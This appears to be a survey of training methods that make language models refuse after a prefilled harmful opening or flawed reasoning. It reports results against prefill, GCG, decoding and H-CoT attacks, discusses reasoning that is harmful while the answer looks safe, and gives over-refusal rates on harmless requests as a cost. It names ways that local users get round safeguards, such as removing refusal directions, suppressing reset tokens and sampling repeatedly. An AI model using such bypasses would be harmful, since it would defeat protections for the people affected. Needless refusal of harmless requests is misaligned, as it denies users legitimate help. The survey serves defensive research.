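Ordinary safety training contains almost no replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, so the obvious remedy is to write some and train on them. Qi and colleagues did this in 2024 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Most later methods adapt parts of their approach or are compared with it.

### Recovery training

Recovery training teaches a model to switch to a refusal when a reply has already begun harmfully. Each training example consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful reply, and a refusal directly after them. Half the time k is 0, so the example is an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful reply can be cut off mid-sentence, so the text may not be coherent.

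Training on refusals alone could make the model less useful. The recipe therefore adds ordinary instructions x′ from Alpaca, a public collection, each paired with the reply y′ that the original model gave. The quantity to minimise is:

α × average[ −log P(r | x, h₁ … h_k) ] + (1 − α) × average[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. Since half of the triplets have k = 0, actual recoveries get only about a tenth of the weight. The first term counts only the refusal tokens. The harmful tokens are just context, so training doesn't make the model more likely to write them. The first refusal token after the cut adds 4.6 nats to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 0.01, but only 0.5 once that probability has risen to 0.6.

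Training on harmful openings supplied by the developer avoids the fading signal that weakens reinforcement learning. The training signal at token 50 is just as strong even if the model refuses every direct request.

The experiment used only 256 triplets. Meta hasn't published its training pipeline, so Qi and colleagues trained the finished model further instead of adding the examples to its original safety training. The table gives attack success rates before and after this further training. MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful requests.

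| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training used no GCG suffixes or unusual decoding settings, yet it reduced the success of both attacks. This supports the view that they exploit the same weakness as prefill. The trained model can still switch to a refusal after a reply starts with an unlikely opening. The smaller improvement against GCG may have to do with the suffix staying in the context throughout the reply.

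The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers. Together with the prefill results, this suggests that the changes at those positions favour refusal, though it would prove little alone. When Qi and colleagues trained both models further on ordinary data, the trained model lost less of its refusal than the original did, but deliberately harmful data could still break its refusal.

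The training slightly lowered the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison with the replies of an older OpenAI model, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But AlpacaEval mostly measures general helpfulness, so it might not reveal whether a model had started refusing harmless requests that contain alarming words.

### Refusing late and starting again

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) describes DeRTa, a method closely related to recovery training, and reports results for a much larger model, Llama 3 70B. DeRTa also trains on refusals that follow part of a harmful reply, and it adds a second objective that reinforces the switch from harmful text to refusal. With ordinary safety training, only 20% of refusal words appeared after the start of a safe reply. With the second objective, 22.3% of replies contained refusal words after the thirtieth token.

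Training on harmful openings alone reduced the success rate of a completion attack, which gets the model to continue a text, from 90.5% to 25.0%. This is still well above the rate Qi and colleagues found with prefills, but the model and the attack were both different. A later variant of this training inserts harmful text in the middle of a refusal, and some developers of reasoning models apply it to the reasoning stage.

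*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains a model to generate a special reset token when its reply has become unsafe, and then to write a new reply from scratch. The unsafe text stays in the context, where it can help the model write a safer second version. When generation ends, the software discards everything up to and including the reset token and returns the rest to the user. The new replies were almost always safe, so the method allows only one reset.

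Training for this resembles recovery training. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) explains that reset methods typically use supervised fine-tuning with the harmful segment left out of the loss, often followed by DPO. In its own method, the model names the type of violation and states how far back to go, so it doesn't have to discard a long reply because of one bad sentence. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) also lets the model go back to any point, and an operator can switch backtracking off for a particular policy or change how often it occurs.

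All three backtracking methods suit a host that controls decoding and shows customers only the finished reply. On a local machine, the person making the request also runs the software, so they can read the text it was supposed to discard. The adjustable rate of backtracking is useful to a host, but a local user can reduce it to zero by preventing the software from ever selecting the reset token.

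Recovery training and DeRTa need no help from the software, because the refusal consists of ordinary words generated from the model's own probabilities. But a user can still sample many replies. If every request had a 4.5% chance of a harmful reply on each attempt, 50 attempts would produce at least one harmful reply for about 90% of requests. The figure would be lower if the failures were concentrated on certain requests.

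### Completion training

Bach and colleagues think safety training is incomplete for the later tokens of a reply. They had already shown that a change to decoding could restore refusal after a short prefill, but the change requires running the base model alongside the aligned one, and a local user can leave it out. Their completion training aims to train the same effect into the model's parameters.

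The model learns from an artificial teacher, which computes its score for each token from the scores of the two models:

teacher = 1.2 × aligned − 0.2 × base

If the aligned model scores a token at 4 and the base model at 2, the teacher's score is 4.4. If the scores are reversed, it is 1.6. The teacher exaggerates the changes made by alignment, including safety training. The student matches the teacher's probabilities on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is meant to keep the student capable.

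A second part of the loss uses the 330 HEx-PHI requests with harmful answers. At each position, it penalises the squared scores of the 100 tokens that the base model favours most over the aligned one. The penalty grows with the share of the vocabulary that the base model favours. Squaring pulls scores towards zero from either side, so a token with a score of 5 becomes less likely, but one with a score of −5 could become more likely. This differs slightly from the suppression that Bach and colleagues describe.

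Bach and colleagues also reran Qi's method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Prefills succeeded 23.0% of the time on the untreated model, 0.8% after recovery training and 0.5% after completion training. If the test used about as many requests as the 384 in one of their other experiments, the last two figures differ by a single reply. GCG attacks succeeded 51.0%, 1.6% and 0.4% of the time, respectively. After further training on ordinary instructions, both treated models gave harmful replies to 4.4% of requests, compared with 21.4% for the untreated model. These results don't show that either method is better than the other.

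Newer models were harder to fix. Completion training lowered prefill success from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The rates before training suggest that Llama 2 was an unusually easy model to start with. Bach and colleagues ran Qi's method only on Llama 2, so its 0.8% result there is weak evidence of how it would do on the other three models.

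Scores on general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 1.2 points. Bach and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. This omission matters because the penalty applies only to harmful requests and the harmless training data consists of mathematics, so the model gets no practice at telling dangerous questions from ones that only sound dangerous.

### Training without the usual refusal signal

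Other methods work on hidden states. If removing one direction from these states is enough to stop a model refusing, a developer can remove that direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines this with recovery training in a method called DeepRefusal.

They first find a refusal direction v of length 1 and keep it fixed, because a direction recomputed during training proved unstable. For a hidden state h, removal means:

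h′ = h − (h·v) v

In the earlier example, with h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 2.0 and the new state is (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. The training program randomly selects layers, then tokens within those layers. If it selects each layer and each token with probability 0.5, it changes a given token at a given layer a quarter of the time. The model must therefore produce the refusal with different parts of its usual signal missing. Some examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, as in Qi's recipe, and α is again 0.2.

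Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal cut attack success rates by about 95% on average across four model families and six attacks. The method combines training with the model's refusal direction removed and training on replies that begin with harmful text, and the average doesn't show how much each contributes to the gain against prefills.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) give a partial answer, because their method removes directions without using harmful openings. They call ordinary refusal fail-open, meaning the model complies when one part of the mechanism fails. They aim for several independent mechanisms, any of which can produce a refusal.

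Training runs for ten rounds. Each round searches for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, removes it together with all the directions from earlier rounds, and trains the model until it refuses without them. The data consists of 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 4,700 harmless requests with helpful replies, all written by the original model. On the harmless requests, a KL penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to what they were.

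On Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions afterwards raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a version that removed only the latest direction in each round, the rate rose to 97%. The last five directions were hardly active on any prompts, which suggests that the model had begun to refuse in some way that a single direction doesn't capture.

The method reduced the average success rate of six attacks that alter the request to 1.6% across five models. It was less effective against prefills, whose average success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Prefill success rates were at or below 5.5% on two sizes of Gemma 2 and on Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B nevertheless had the lowest average success rate for attacks that alter the request, at 0.5%.

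A likely explanation is that every refusal in the training data starts at the first token of the reply, so the model learns several ways to refuse at that point but isn't trained to refuse later. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may also need training on prefilled replies. They tested only their own method against prefills, so there is no direct comparison with DeepRefusal.

Recovery training held up unevenly against repeated rewording. After 7,200 attempts per request, the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests with the original Llama 2, 58% after recovery training, 24% after DeepRefusal and 14% after fail-closed training. On Gemma 2 2B, it had succeeded on 82% of requests with the original model and on 8% to 12% after each of the three methods.

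### Matching the reply the model would have given

Consistency training is meant to make a model behave the same way whether or not someone has tampered with its input. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to prefills on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-IT in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*.

The version that worked trains the model to match the original model's output probabilities. The original model receives a harmful request with no prefill, and the program records its probabilities for the first token of the reply. The model in training receives the same request with a prefill. At every position in the prefill, the loss measures the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the recorded ones. If the original model would have opened with a refusal, the new model learns to begin one at any point in the prefill. In effect, this is recovery training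 with the original model's opening as the target, so it doesn't need a written refusal for each example. A small additional term trains on complete refusals to stop the model from complying with every request.

Before training, a prefill raised the compliance rate by 52 percentage points on Llama and 36 on Gemma. After training, the increase was 0 on both. The test had only 50 request-prefill pairs, so even if no attack succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%. Each increase is the compliance rate with a prefill minus the rate without one, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses.

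Three other versions trained the model to match internal states or attention patterns. Two did little or nothing useful on their own, and the third worked only when combined with the output-level loss. This is because a prefill leaves the hidden states of the request unchanged, so comparing them gives the model nothing to learn. One of these versions even made Gemma worse, raising its figure from 36 to 80 points.

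Training against other attacks partly protected against prefills. On a different set of prefills, output-level training on altered requests alone reduced the effect on Gemma from 52 to 34 points, a much smaller reduction than training on prefills achieved.

Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than one point after output-level training on prefills, but by almost nine points after the internal-state version that had made Gemma worse. Gautam and colleagues do not give an over-refusal rate. A risk specific to this method is that a model trained to restart its reply partway through a supplied opening might also do so when people use prefill for harmless purposes, such as fixing the format of an answer.

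### Training a character instead of a refusal

Safe-role training contains comparatively few refusals. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) wanted models to refuse because of general values instead of a memorised opening. They had a large model, Qwen3-Max, describe an honest, kind and capable character and then answer questions as that character. Most of the questions, such as whether the person makes friends easily, came from personality tests and a survey of social values. Qwen3-Max then turned the questions into everyday situations so that the trained model wouldn't just learn to fill in questionnaires. The training set also includes 240 harmful requests with refusals in the character's voice.

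For comparison, other copies were trained on ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests, with nearly the same total number of tokens. The table shows prefill success rates averaged over three sets of requests.

| Model | Before training | Plain refusals | Safe role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 59.6% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 75.9% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
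| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 70.4% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, aligned | 22.5% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, aligned | 2.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

The column for plain refusals is evidence about shallow alignment. The three base models trained on plain refusals looked safe without a prefill, giving harmful replies to only 2% to 6% of requests on average. Training with the safe role preserved much more of that protection after a prefill, even though none of its example replies began with harmful text.

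Models that already had safety training gained little. The aligned Qwen2.5-3B became more vulnerable to prefills, with its rate on AdvBench rising from 34.2% to 49.0%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the new role may conflict with a character the model has already acquired. This seriously limits the method's use for repairing released models, but matters less to a developer starting from a base model. Pang and colleagues did not compare the method with recovery training, which is a much stronger alternative than plain refusals.

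### The cost in refused harmless requests

A model can resist every attack by refusing everything, so these results mean little without a test on harmless requests. In the broadest comparison, Coalson and Hong gave each model 50 harmless requests from XSTest that sound alarming. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained no refusal phrase.

| Model | Untreated | Recovery training | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
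|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72 | 30 | 60 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 26 | 70 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98 | 40 | 34 | 88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 62 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94 | 98 | 72 | 96 |

Recovery training seems to do much more harm here than in Qi's own test. On Llama 3 8B, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98% to 26%. The same model still answered 96.8% of ordinary Alpaca requests, so most of the over-refusal was on questions that sound dangerous. The loss of quality was broader, with its MT-Bench score dropping from 6.4 to 3.8. The 100% for Gemma 2 9B isn't a success, because recovery training hardly changed the model. Attacks that alter the request still succeeded 39.6% of the time, compared with 47.5% before.

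With 50 requests per model, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours fail-closed training, whose harmless data included 200 other XSTest requests that closely resemble the 50 in the test. Recovery training as Qi and colleagues designed it used only ordinary instructions as harmless data, so adding harmless requests that sound alarming might prevent many of its refusals of harmless requests.

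Fail-closed training also kept its advantage on Granite 4.1 8B, an IBM model from 2026. The model trained this way answered all 50 harmless requests, compared with 38% for DeepRefusal, although DeepRefusal did slightly better against attacks, at 0.7% to 1.9%.

Pang and colleagues' results show the trade-off within a single method. They trained one version on the original questionnaires and refusals, and another on the same data plus the everyday situations, which made refusals a smaller share. Compliance here means the model fully answered a harmless XSTest request. LRC-4B is a small model distilled from an aligned Qwen model.

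| Model | Prefill success, without situations | Prefill success, with situations | Compliance, without situations | Compliance, with situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.2% | 19.6% | 20.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.4% | 23.3% | 9.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6% | 16.5% | 34.4% | 54.0% |
| LRC-4B | 3.6% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 48.8% |

The Gemma model with a 4.4% success rate for prefill attacks fully answered fewer than one in ten harmless requests. Someone who saw only the attack results would have picked the worse model. Adding the situations improved Llama 3.1, the largest of the four models, on both measures, so making a model safer doesn't always make it less useful. It still fully answered only 54% of harmless requests.

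Coalson and Hong count the passes through the model that each training update requires. Recovery training and DeepRefusal need one forward and one backward pass, like ordinary fine-tuning, and fail-closed training needs about two of each. Latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful disturbances to the hidden states, needs 11. Altered requests succeeded against it 2.1% of the time on average, compared with 1.6% for fail-closed training, a difference that could be due to chance.

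### Putting the defence in the prompt

A developer could avoid training by putting instructions or examples of good behaviour in the model's context. Pang and colleagues tested instructions by putting the description of their safe character in LRC-4B's system message. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 24.7% to 16.7%, while training on the character lowered it to 5.0%. Without a prefill, the instruction only slightly reduced the average attack success rate, from 37.2% to 33.0%.

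Text added to the context is only one influence on the reply, and a prefill comes later, directly before the words the model is about to write. The more basic problem with an open-weight model is that the user writes the context. A local user can delete or rewrite example conversations in which the assistant turns back to refusal, just as they can a system message. A host can add such text to every conversation, but it uses up part of the context on each request.

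### How closely the tests resemble the training

A model that has learned to recover from one kind of harmful opening may not recover from another. For each method, the table lists the openings used in training, the openings used in testing, and the largest model tested.

| Method | Harmful openings in training | Openings in the test | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | 1 to 100 tokens of harmful answers | 5 to 40 tokens of harmful answers | 7B |
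| DeRTa | Parts of harmful answers | A completion attack | 70B |
| Completion training | Answers to HEx-PHI requests | Harmful openings for AdvBench requests | 8B |
| Fail-closed training | None | 5 to 25 tokens agreeing to help | 14B |
| Consistency training | 23 openings per ClearHarm request | A separate set for AdvBench requests | 27B |
| Safe-role training | None | One fixed sentence agreeing to help | 8B |

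The match between test and training is clearest in Qi's prefill results, where the test used the same kind of text as the training and stayed well within the depth the training covered. The 3% to 5% figures therefore show that a model can learn to recover, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar openings or harmful text that runs for hundreds of tokens. The GCG and decoding results are better evidence of a general effect because the model had not trained on either attack, and the remaining rates were mostly higher in those tests.

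Models given fail-closed or safe-role training faced a harder test than Qi's because they had not been trained on harmful openings, so their higher failure rates shouldn't count against them in a comparison with Qi's figures. However, safe-role training was tested against only one opening, a generic statement of willingness to help, which the FAR.AI survey found to be among the weakest kinds of prefill. An attacker who could choose the opening would probably do better than these results suggest.

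The consistency training result is the most encouraging because it comes from a fairly large model, varied training and a separate test set, but it is based on 50 pairs. DeRTa is the only method here tested on a model above 27 billion parameters, and its completion attack still succeeded a quarter of the time when training used only harmful openings.

None of these prefill tests let the attacker study the trained model and then tailor an opening to it. In the FAR.AI survey, this tailoring made prefills much more effective against resistant models, and a local user can spend as long on it as they like.

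## Training reasoning models to correct a harmful line of thought

A model that reasons before it answers can start along a harmful line of thought, reconsider, and refuse in the final answer. On a local machine, though, the user can also read and write the reasoning, and a final refusal does little good if the reasoning already contains harmful instructions.

Without special training, models mostly follow the reasoning they are given. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from the smallest and least safe of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models and had other models continue from there. Across four larger R1-Distill models, the average share of safe answers to StrongREJECT requests fell from 58.4% to 37.1%. Reasoning from the safest model in the family raised the average for the four others from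 43.9% to 63.8%. Qwen3-4B, which gave 95.2% safe answers on its own, gave fewer when it continued from either model's reasoning.

The same thing happened in mathematics, where the 32-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it continued the smallest model's reasoning. This agrees with Kwon's finding that a prefill works mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text.

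### Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately

A test that scores only the final answer misses harmful reasoning, and a test of whether the two parts agree gives full marks to a model that is harmful in both. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the one behind *From Shallow to Deep*, therefore report three rates:

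- The safety-aware rate is the share of replies whose reasoning has at least one sentence that recognises the request as harmful and uses this as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect.
- The answer safety rate is the share of final answers that a trained classifier judges safe.
- The disagreement rate is the share of replies in which one part is safe and the other is not. Here the reasoning counts as safe if it has a safety-aware sentence or if the classifier finds the whole of it harmless.

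The table gives these rates on StrongREJECT for five released models, first with each model's own reasoning and then with a harmful opening supplied for that reasoning.

| Model | Safety-aware, own → supplied | Safe answer, own → supplied | Disagreement, own → supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 8B | 89.1 → 52.1 | 99.4 → 97.4 | 5.8 → 37.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.8 → 39.3 | 53.0 → 50.2 | 23.6 → 28.8 |
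| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 90.7 → 53.4 | 99.4 → 87.9 | 2.6 → 33.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.8 → 32.9 | 61.0 → 53.7 | 26.2 → 25.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 → 97.8 | 100 → 98.7 | 0.0 → 1.6 |

Gemma's answers alone would suggest that the supplied reasoning had almost no effect. Disagreement between the reasoning and the answers is also a poor measure by itself. Zhou and colleagues write that it rises for every model, but it fell slightly for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B because the model's reasoning and answers both became less safe.

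They call the mismatch "deceptive safety alignment", though the measurement does not test for intent. They also count reasoning as safe if it lays out a harmful method and only then recognises the problem, even though a local user can still read the method. The automatic labels seem fairly sound, matching the majority of three human readers on 92 of 100 replies.

To explain the mismatch, Zhou and colleagues compared the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests at the start of the reasoning and at the start of the answer. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the distance between the centres of the two groups on a two-dimensional plot was 8.5 before the reasoning and 59.1 before the answer. This resembles the drop in the refusal signal that Yang, Yu and colleagues found at the first token of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to training that rewards only the answer. But the distance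 also grew in GPT-OSS-20B, from 15.2 to 64.1, and that model's reasoning and answers hardly ever disagreed, so the gap can't fully explain the mismatch.

### Starting from flawed reasoning

Peng and colleagues' training method, RECAP, applies recovery training to the reasoning stage. It uses reinforcement learning but supplies the harmful openings that a model seldom writes once it has learnt to refuse. For half of the safety-related requests in training, the reasoning starts with up to 500 words from another model, and the model being trained has to finish the reasoning and write the answer.

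The supplied text always steers the model toward the wrong response. For harmful requests, it comes from a weakly aligned model that tends to comply. For harmless requests that sound dangerous, it comes from a model the researchers made overcautious, so it leans towards an unnecessary refusal. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the training update uses only the tokens the model wrote itself.

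For each request, the model writes 16 replies, and the training compares each reward R with the others in the group:

advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a safe answer earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one 0. If the model refuses all 16 times, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from the request, which is the problem Razin and colleagues described. If a harmful opening makes 12 of the 16 replies harmful, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The four replies that recover then each get an advantage of about 1.73 and the 12 failures about −0.58, which gives the model a difference to learn from.

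Peng and colleagues trained two R1-Distill models on 5,000 requests, including 3,000 mathematics problems with no flawed opening. For comparison, they trained copies on the same requests with ordinary reinforcement learning. WildJailbreak consists of requests that disguise a harmful purpose. The XSTest row gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered helpfully.

| Test (%) | 8B, before | 8B, ordinary | 8B, RECAP | 14B, before | 14B, ordinary | 14B, RECAP |
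|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Same, harmful reasoning supplied | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak, safe answers | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| XSTest, helpful answers | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| MATH-500, correct | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

Ordinary training made both models look almost perfectly safe on plain requests, but left a gap of nearly 20 points when someone else had written the start of the reasoning. RECAP closed most of that gap and avoided the rise in over-refusal that ordinary training caused in the smaller model, probably because it also trained the model to override needless caution.

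This works only if the supplied opening is flawed. When the researchers supplied safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with ordinary training, because it could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. Supplying a harmful opening for every harmful request also worked less well than supplying one for half of them, because the model got no practice at starting safely on its own.

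### Repeated interference

Peng and colleagues then tried to undo the recovery. In one test, they replaced all of the model's reasoning with harmful text, so the model wrote only the answer. The RECAP models still gave safe answers to 98.1% and 96.5% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary training.

In another test, the researchers let the 8-billion-parameter RECAP model recover, then told it to disregard what it had written and supplied the harmful reasoning again. Over three rounds, its share of safe answers fell from 98.7% to 98.1% to 97.4%, which is four, six and then eight unsafe answers to 313 requests. The model with ordinary training gave 65 unsafe answers, then 93, then 95. RECAP is far more robust here, but three rounds are too few to tell whether its slow decline would level off.

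The harmful reasoning in these tests came from a model closely related to the one used in training, and the researchers did not tailor the reasoning to the model under attack. They scored only the final answer, so a reply that gives a detailed method in its reasoning but ends with a refusal counts as a success for RECAP.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

SARA, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed, keeps RECAP's flawed openings but changes the reward for harmful requests to:

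reward = ½ × C × E + ½ × A

A classifier scores A, the safety of the answer, and C, the safety of the reasoning as a whole, from 0 to 1. E measures how early the model recognises the harm. It equals 1 − k/N, where N is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the number before the first safety-aware sentence. If no sentence is safety-aware, E is 0.

A reply with 20 sentences of reasoning, five of which come before the first safety-aware one, has an E of 0.75. If C is 0.8 and A is 1, the reward is 0.8. A reply that refuses without any safety-aware sentence in its reasoning gets 0.5. A reward based only on the answer would give both replies 1.

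Zhou and colleagues trained two models with each method and tested them on StrongREJECT with harmful reasoning supplied. Agreement is 100% minus the disagreement rate.

| Model | Training | Safety-aware reasoning | Safe answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | None | 53.4 | 87.9 | 66.8 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | RECAP | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | SARA | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 |
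| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 32.9 | 53.7 | 74.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | RECAP | 70.9 | 99.0 | 80.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SARA | 77.0 | 95.9 | 84.7 |

SARA raised the safety-aware rate by 17.3 points over RECAP on one model and 6.1 on the other, but it also raised the number of unsafe answers, from about two to eight on the smaller model and from three to 13 on the larger.

The design of the reward is a likely explanation. One reply might recognise the harm in its first sentence but still end in a harmful answer, while another reasons harmfully throughout and then refuses. A reward for the answer alone gives the first reply 0 and the second 1. SARA's reward can give both 0.5, in which case training doesn't favour the refusal. Results for the separate parts of the reward, on the smaller model, support this explanation. Training on early recognition alone gave 71.6% safety-aware reasoning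 but only 93.3% safe answers, while training on the overall safety of the reasoning gave 64.2% safety-aware reasoning and 99.4% safe answers. The lower rate of safe answers therefore seems to come from rewarding early recognition, which doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply acts on it.

RECAP is therefore the better choice for a service that hides the reasoning. A local user can read the reasoning, so the relevant measure is the share of replies in which both the reasoning and the answer are safe. Zhou and colleagues don't report that share, but it can be bounded from the rates they do report. On the smaller model, it is between 83% and 85% with SARA and about 70% to 71% with RECAP. On the larger model, it is between 81% and 85% with SARA and about 80% or 81% with RECAP, so SARA's advantage there may be very small.

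SARA also refused fewer harmless requests on the smaller model. It answered 91.2% of a difficult set called OR-Bench-hard, compared with 67.0% for RECAP and 67.6% before training. On the larger model, all three figures were above 96%.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues retrained RECAP on a smaller scale, with 2,000 requests and four replies to each. They also built the harmful openings for training and testing by the same procedure, which makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar openings. The judge used to pick out safety-aware sentences in the test had also supplied part of SARA's reward. The last problem seems minor, since the gains on the smaller model were similar with two other judges, at 15.3 and 18.2 points.

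Their results also cast some doubt on how much the flawed openings contribute. When they trained the smaller model with the answer-only reward and no flawed openings, 99.8% of its answers after supplied harmful reasoning were still safe. On the larger model, leaving the openings out lowered the rate from 99.0% to 92.7%, a much smaller drop than the gap Peng and colleagues found. With SARA's reward, including the openings lowered the smaller model's safety-aware rate on a set of plain harmful requests from 89.0% to 72.8%.

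Neither method worked well against H-CoT, an attack that targets a model's safety reasoning and was not part of either method's training. The SARA models gave safe answers 52% and 56% of the time, and the RECAP models 50% and 56%.

### Four rewards and a larger model

SAVeR², which Sun and colleagues published in November 2026, divides the reward further. It rewards the model separately for recognising harm, avoiding harmful content, keeping the two parts consistent and offering something constructive with the refusal. Before GPT-4o scores each of these four, a second language model writes guidelines for the request, such as a list of the harmful details a reply might contain. The model trains on 100 examples of safety reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, to give it a starting point.

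Sun and colleagues tested the models on Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that scores the reasoning and the answer separately. The "single reward" columns show results for models trained by reinforcement learning with one overall safety score per reply.

| Model | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, single reward | Reasoning, SAVeR² | Answer, before | Answer, single reward | Answer, SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
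| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.0 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 51.0 | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.6 | 27.3 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38.4 | 40.9 | 76.3 | 85.1 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 38.0 | not tested | 73.0 | 94.6 | not tested | 98.8 |

In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, a single reward raised the safety of the answers to nearly 100% but barely changed the reasoning. This is the strongest evidence that training a model to give safe answers doesn't make its reasoning safe. SARA's trade-off also looks avoidable, since SAVeR² improved the reasoning and made the answers almost no worse. However, the attacks in SAVeR²'s main tests alter the request and let the model write its own reasoning, which is a much easier condition than the one in which SARA did worse. The extra rewards did little to improve the smallest model's reasoning.

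Sun and colleagues removed one reward at a time from the 7-billion-parameter model's training and found that the reward requiring both parts to be free of harmful content mattered most. Without it, the safety score on WildJailbreak fell from 98.4% to 66.4%. This reward is also the most relevant of the four to a local user, because it penalises harmful detail in the reasoning even if the model then refuses.

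To protect the model's other abilities, SAVeR² compares two directions of change at each update: s, which improves safety, and r, which improves performance on mathematics, code and general knowledge. If they conflict, meaning that s·r is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

s′ = s − (s·r / ‖r‖²) r

For example, if s = (3, −1) and r = (0, 1), then s′ = (3, 0). DeepRefusal uses the same operation to remove a direction from hidden states. Sun and colleagues prove that a small enough update along s′ does not reduce performance on the tasks that r represents, and they say the loss of ability from safety training is effectively eliminated. In their results, however, the 7-billion-parameter model kept its score on MATH-500 but dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

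Over-refusal remained a larger problem. Training raised the same model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this rate to 22.3%, but also lowered the model's average safety score from 99.0% to 96.1%.

### Stating the decision before the reply

In ShallowDefend, Ma and colleagues have the model reason much less, writing only a one-line assessment and a one-line decision before its reply. The decision is a fixed word, so the main version needs no judge to compute the reward. The researchers build each training conversation from a request they know to be harmful or harmless, and the model earns 1 if its last decision matches that label and it then writes a reply. Requiring a reply prevents the model from earning the reward by declaring a refusal and stopping.

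Training raised the average share of safe replies on five sets of attacks spread over several messages from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Instructing the models to use the format, without training, raised it to only 66.3% and 71.8%. Most of the gain came from the decision line. A variant that kept the assessment but dropped the decision was less safe against human-written attacks than the original model. Training again increased over-refusal, which rose on XSTest from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

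Ma and colleagues showed how far the reply depends on the model's decision by replacing its assessment and decision with their own on 104 attacks and letting it write the rest. Even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time when the inserted decision was to refuse. When it was to comply, the untrained models mostly complied, while the trained ones stayed far safer, and one trained Llama model was about as safe as when it made its own decision. Training had therefore also changed what the model does after a bad decision.

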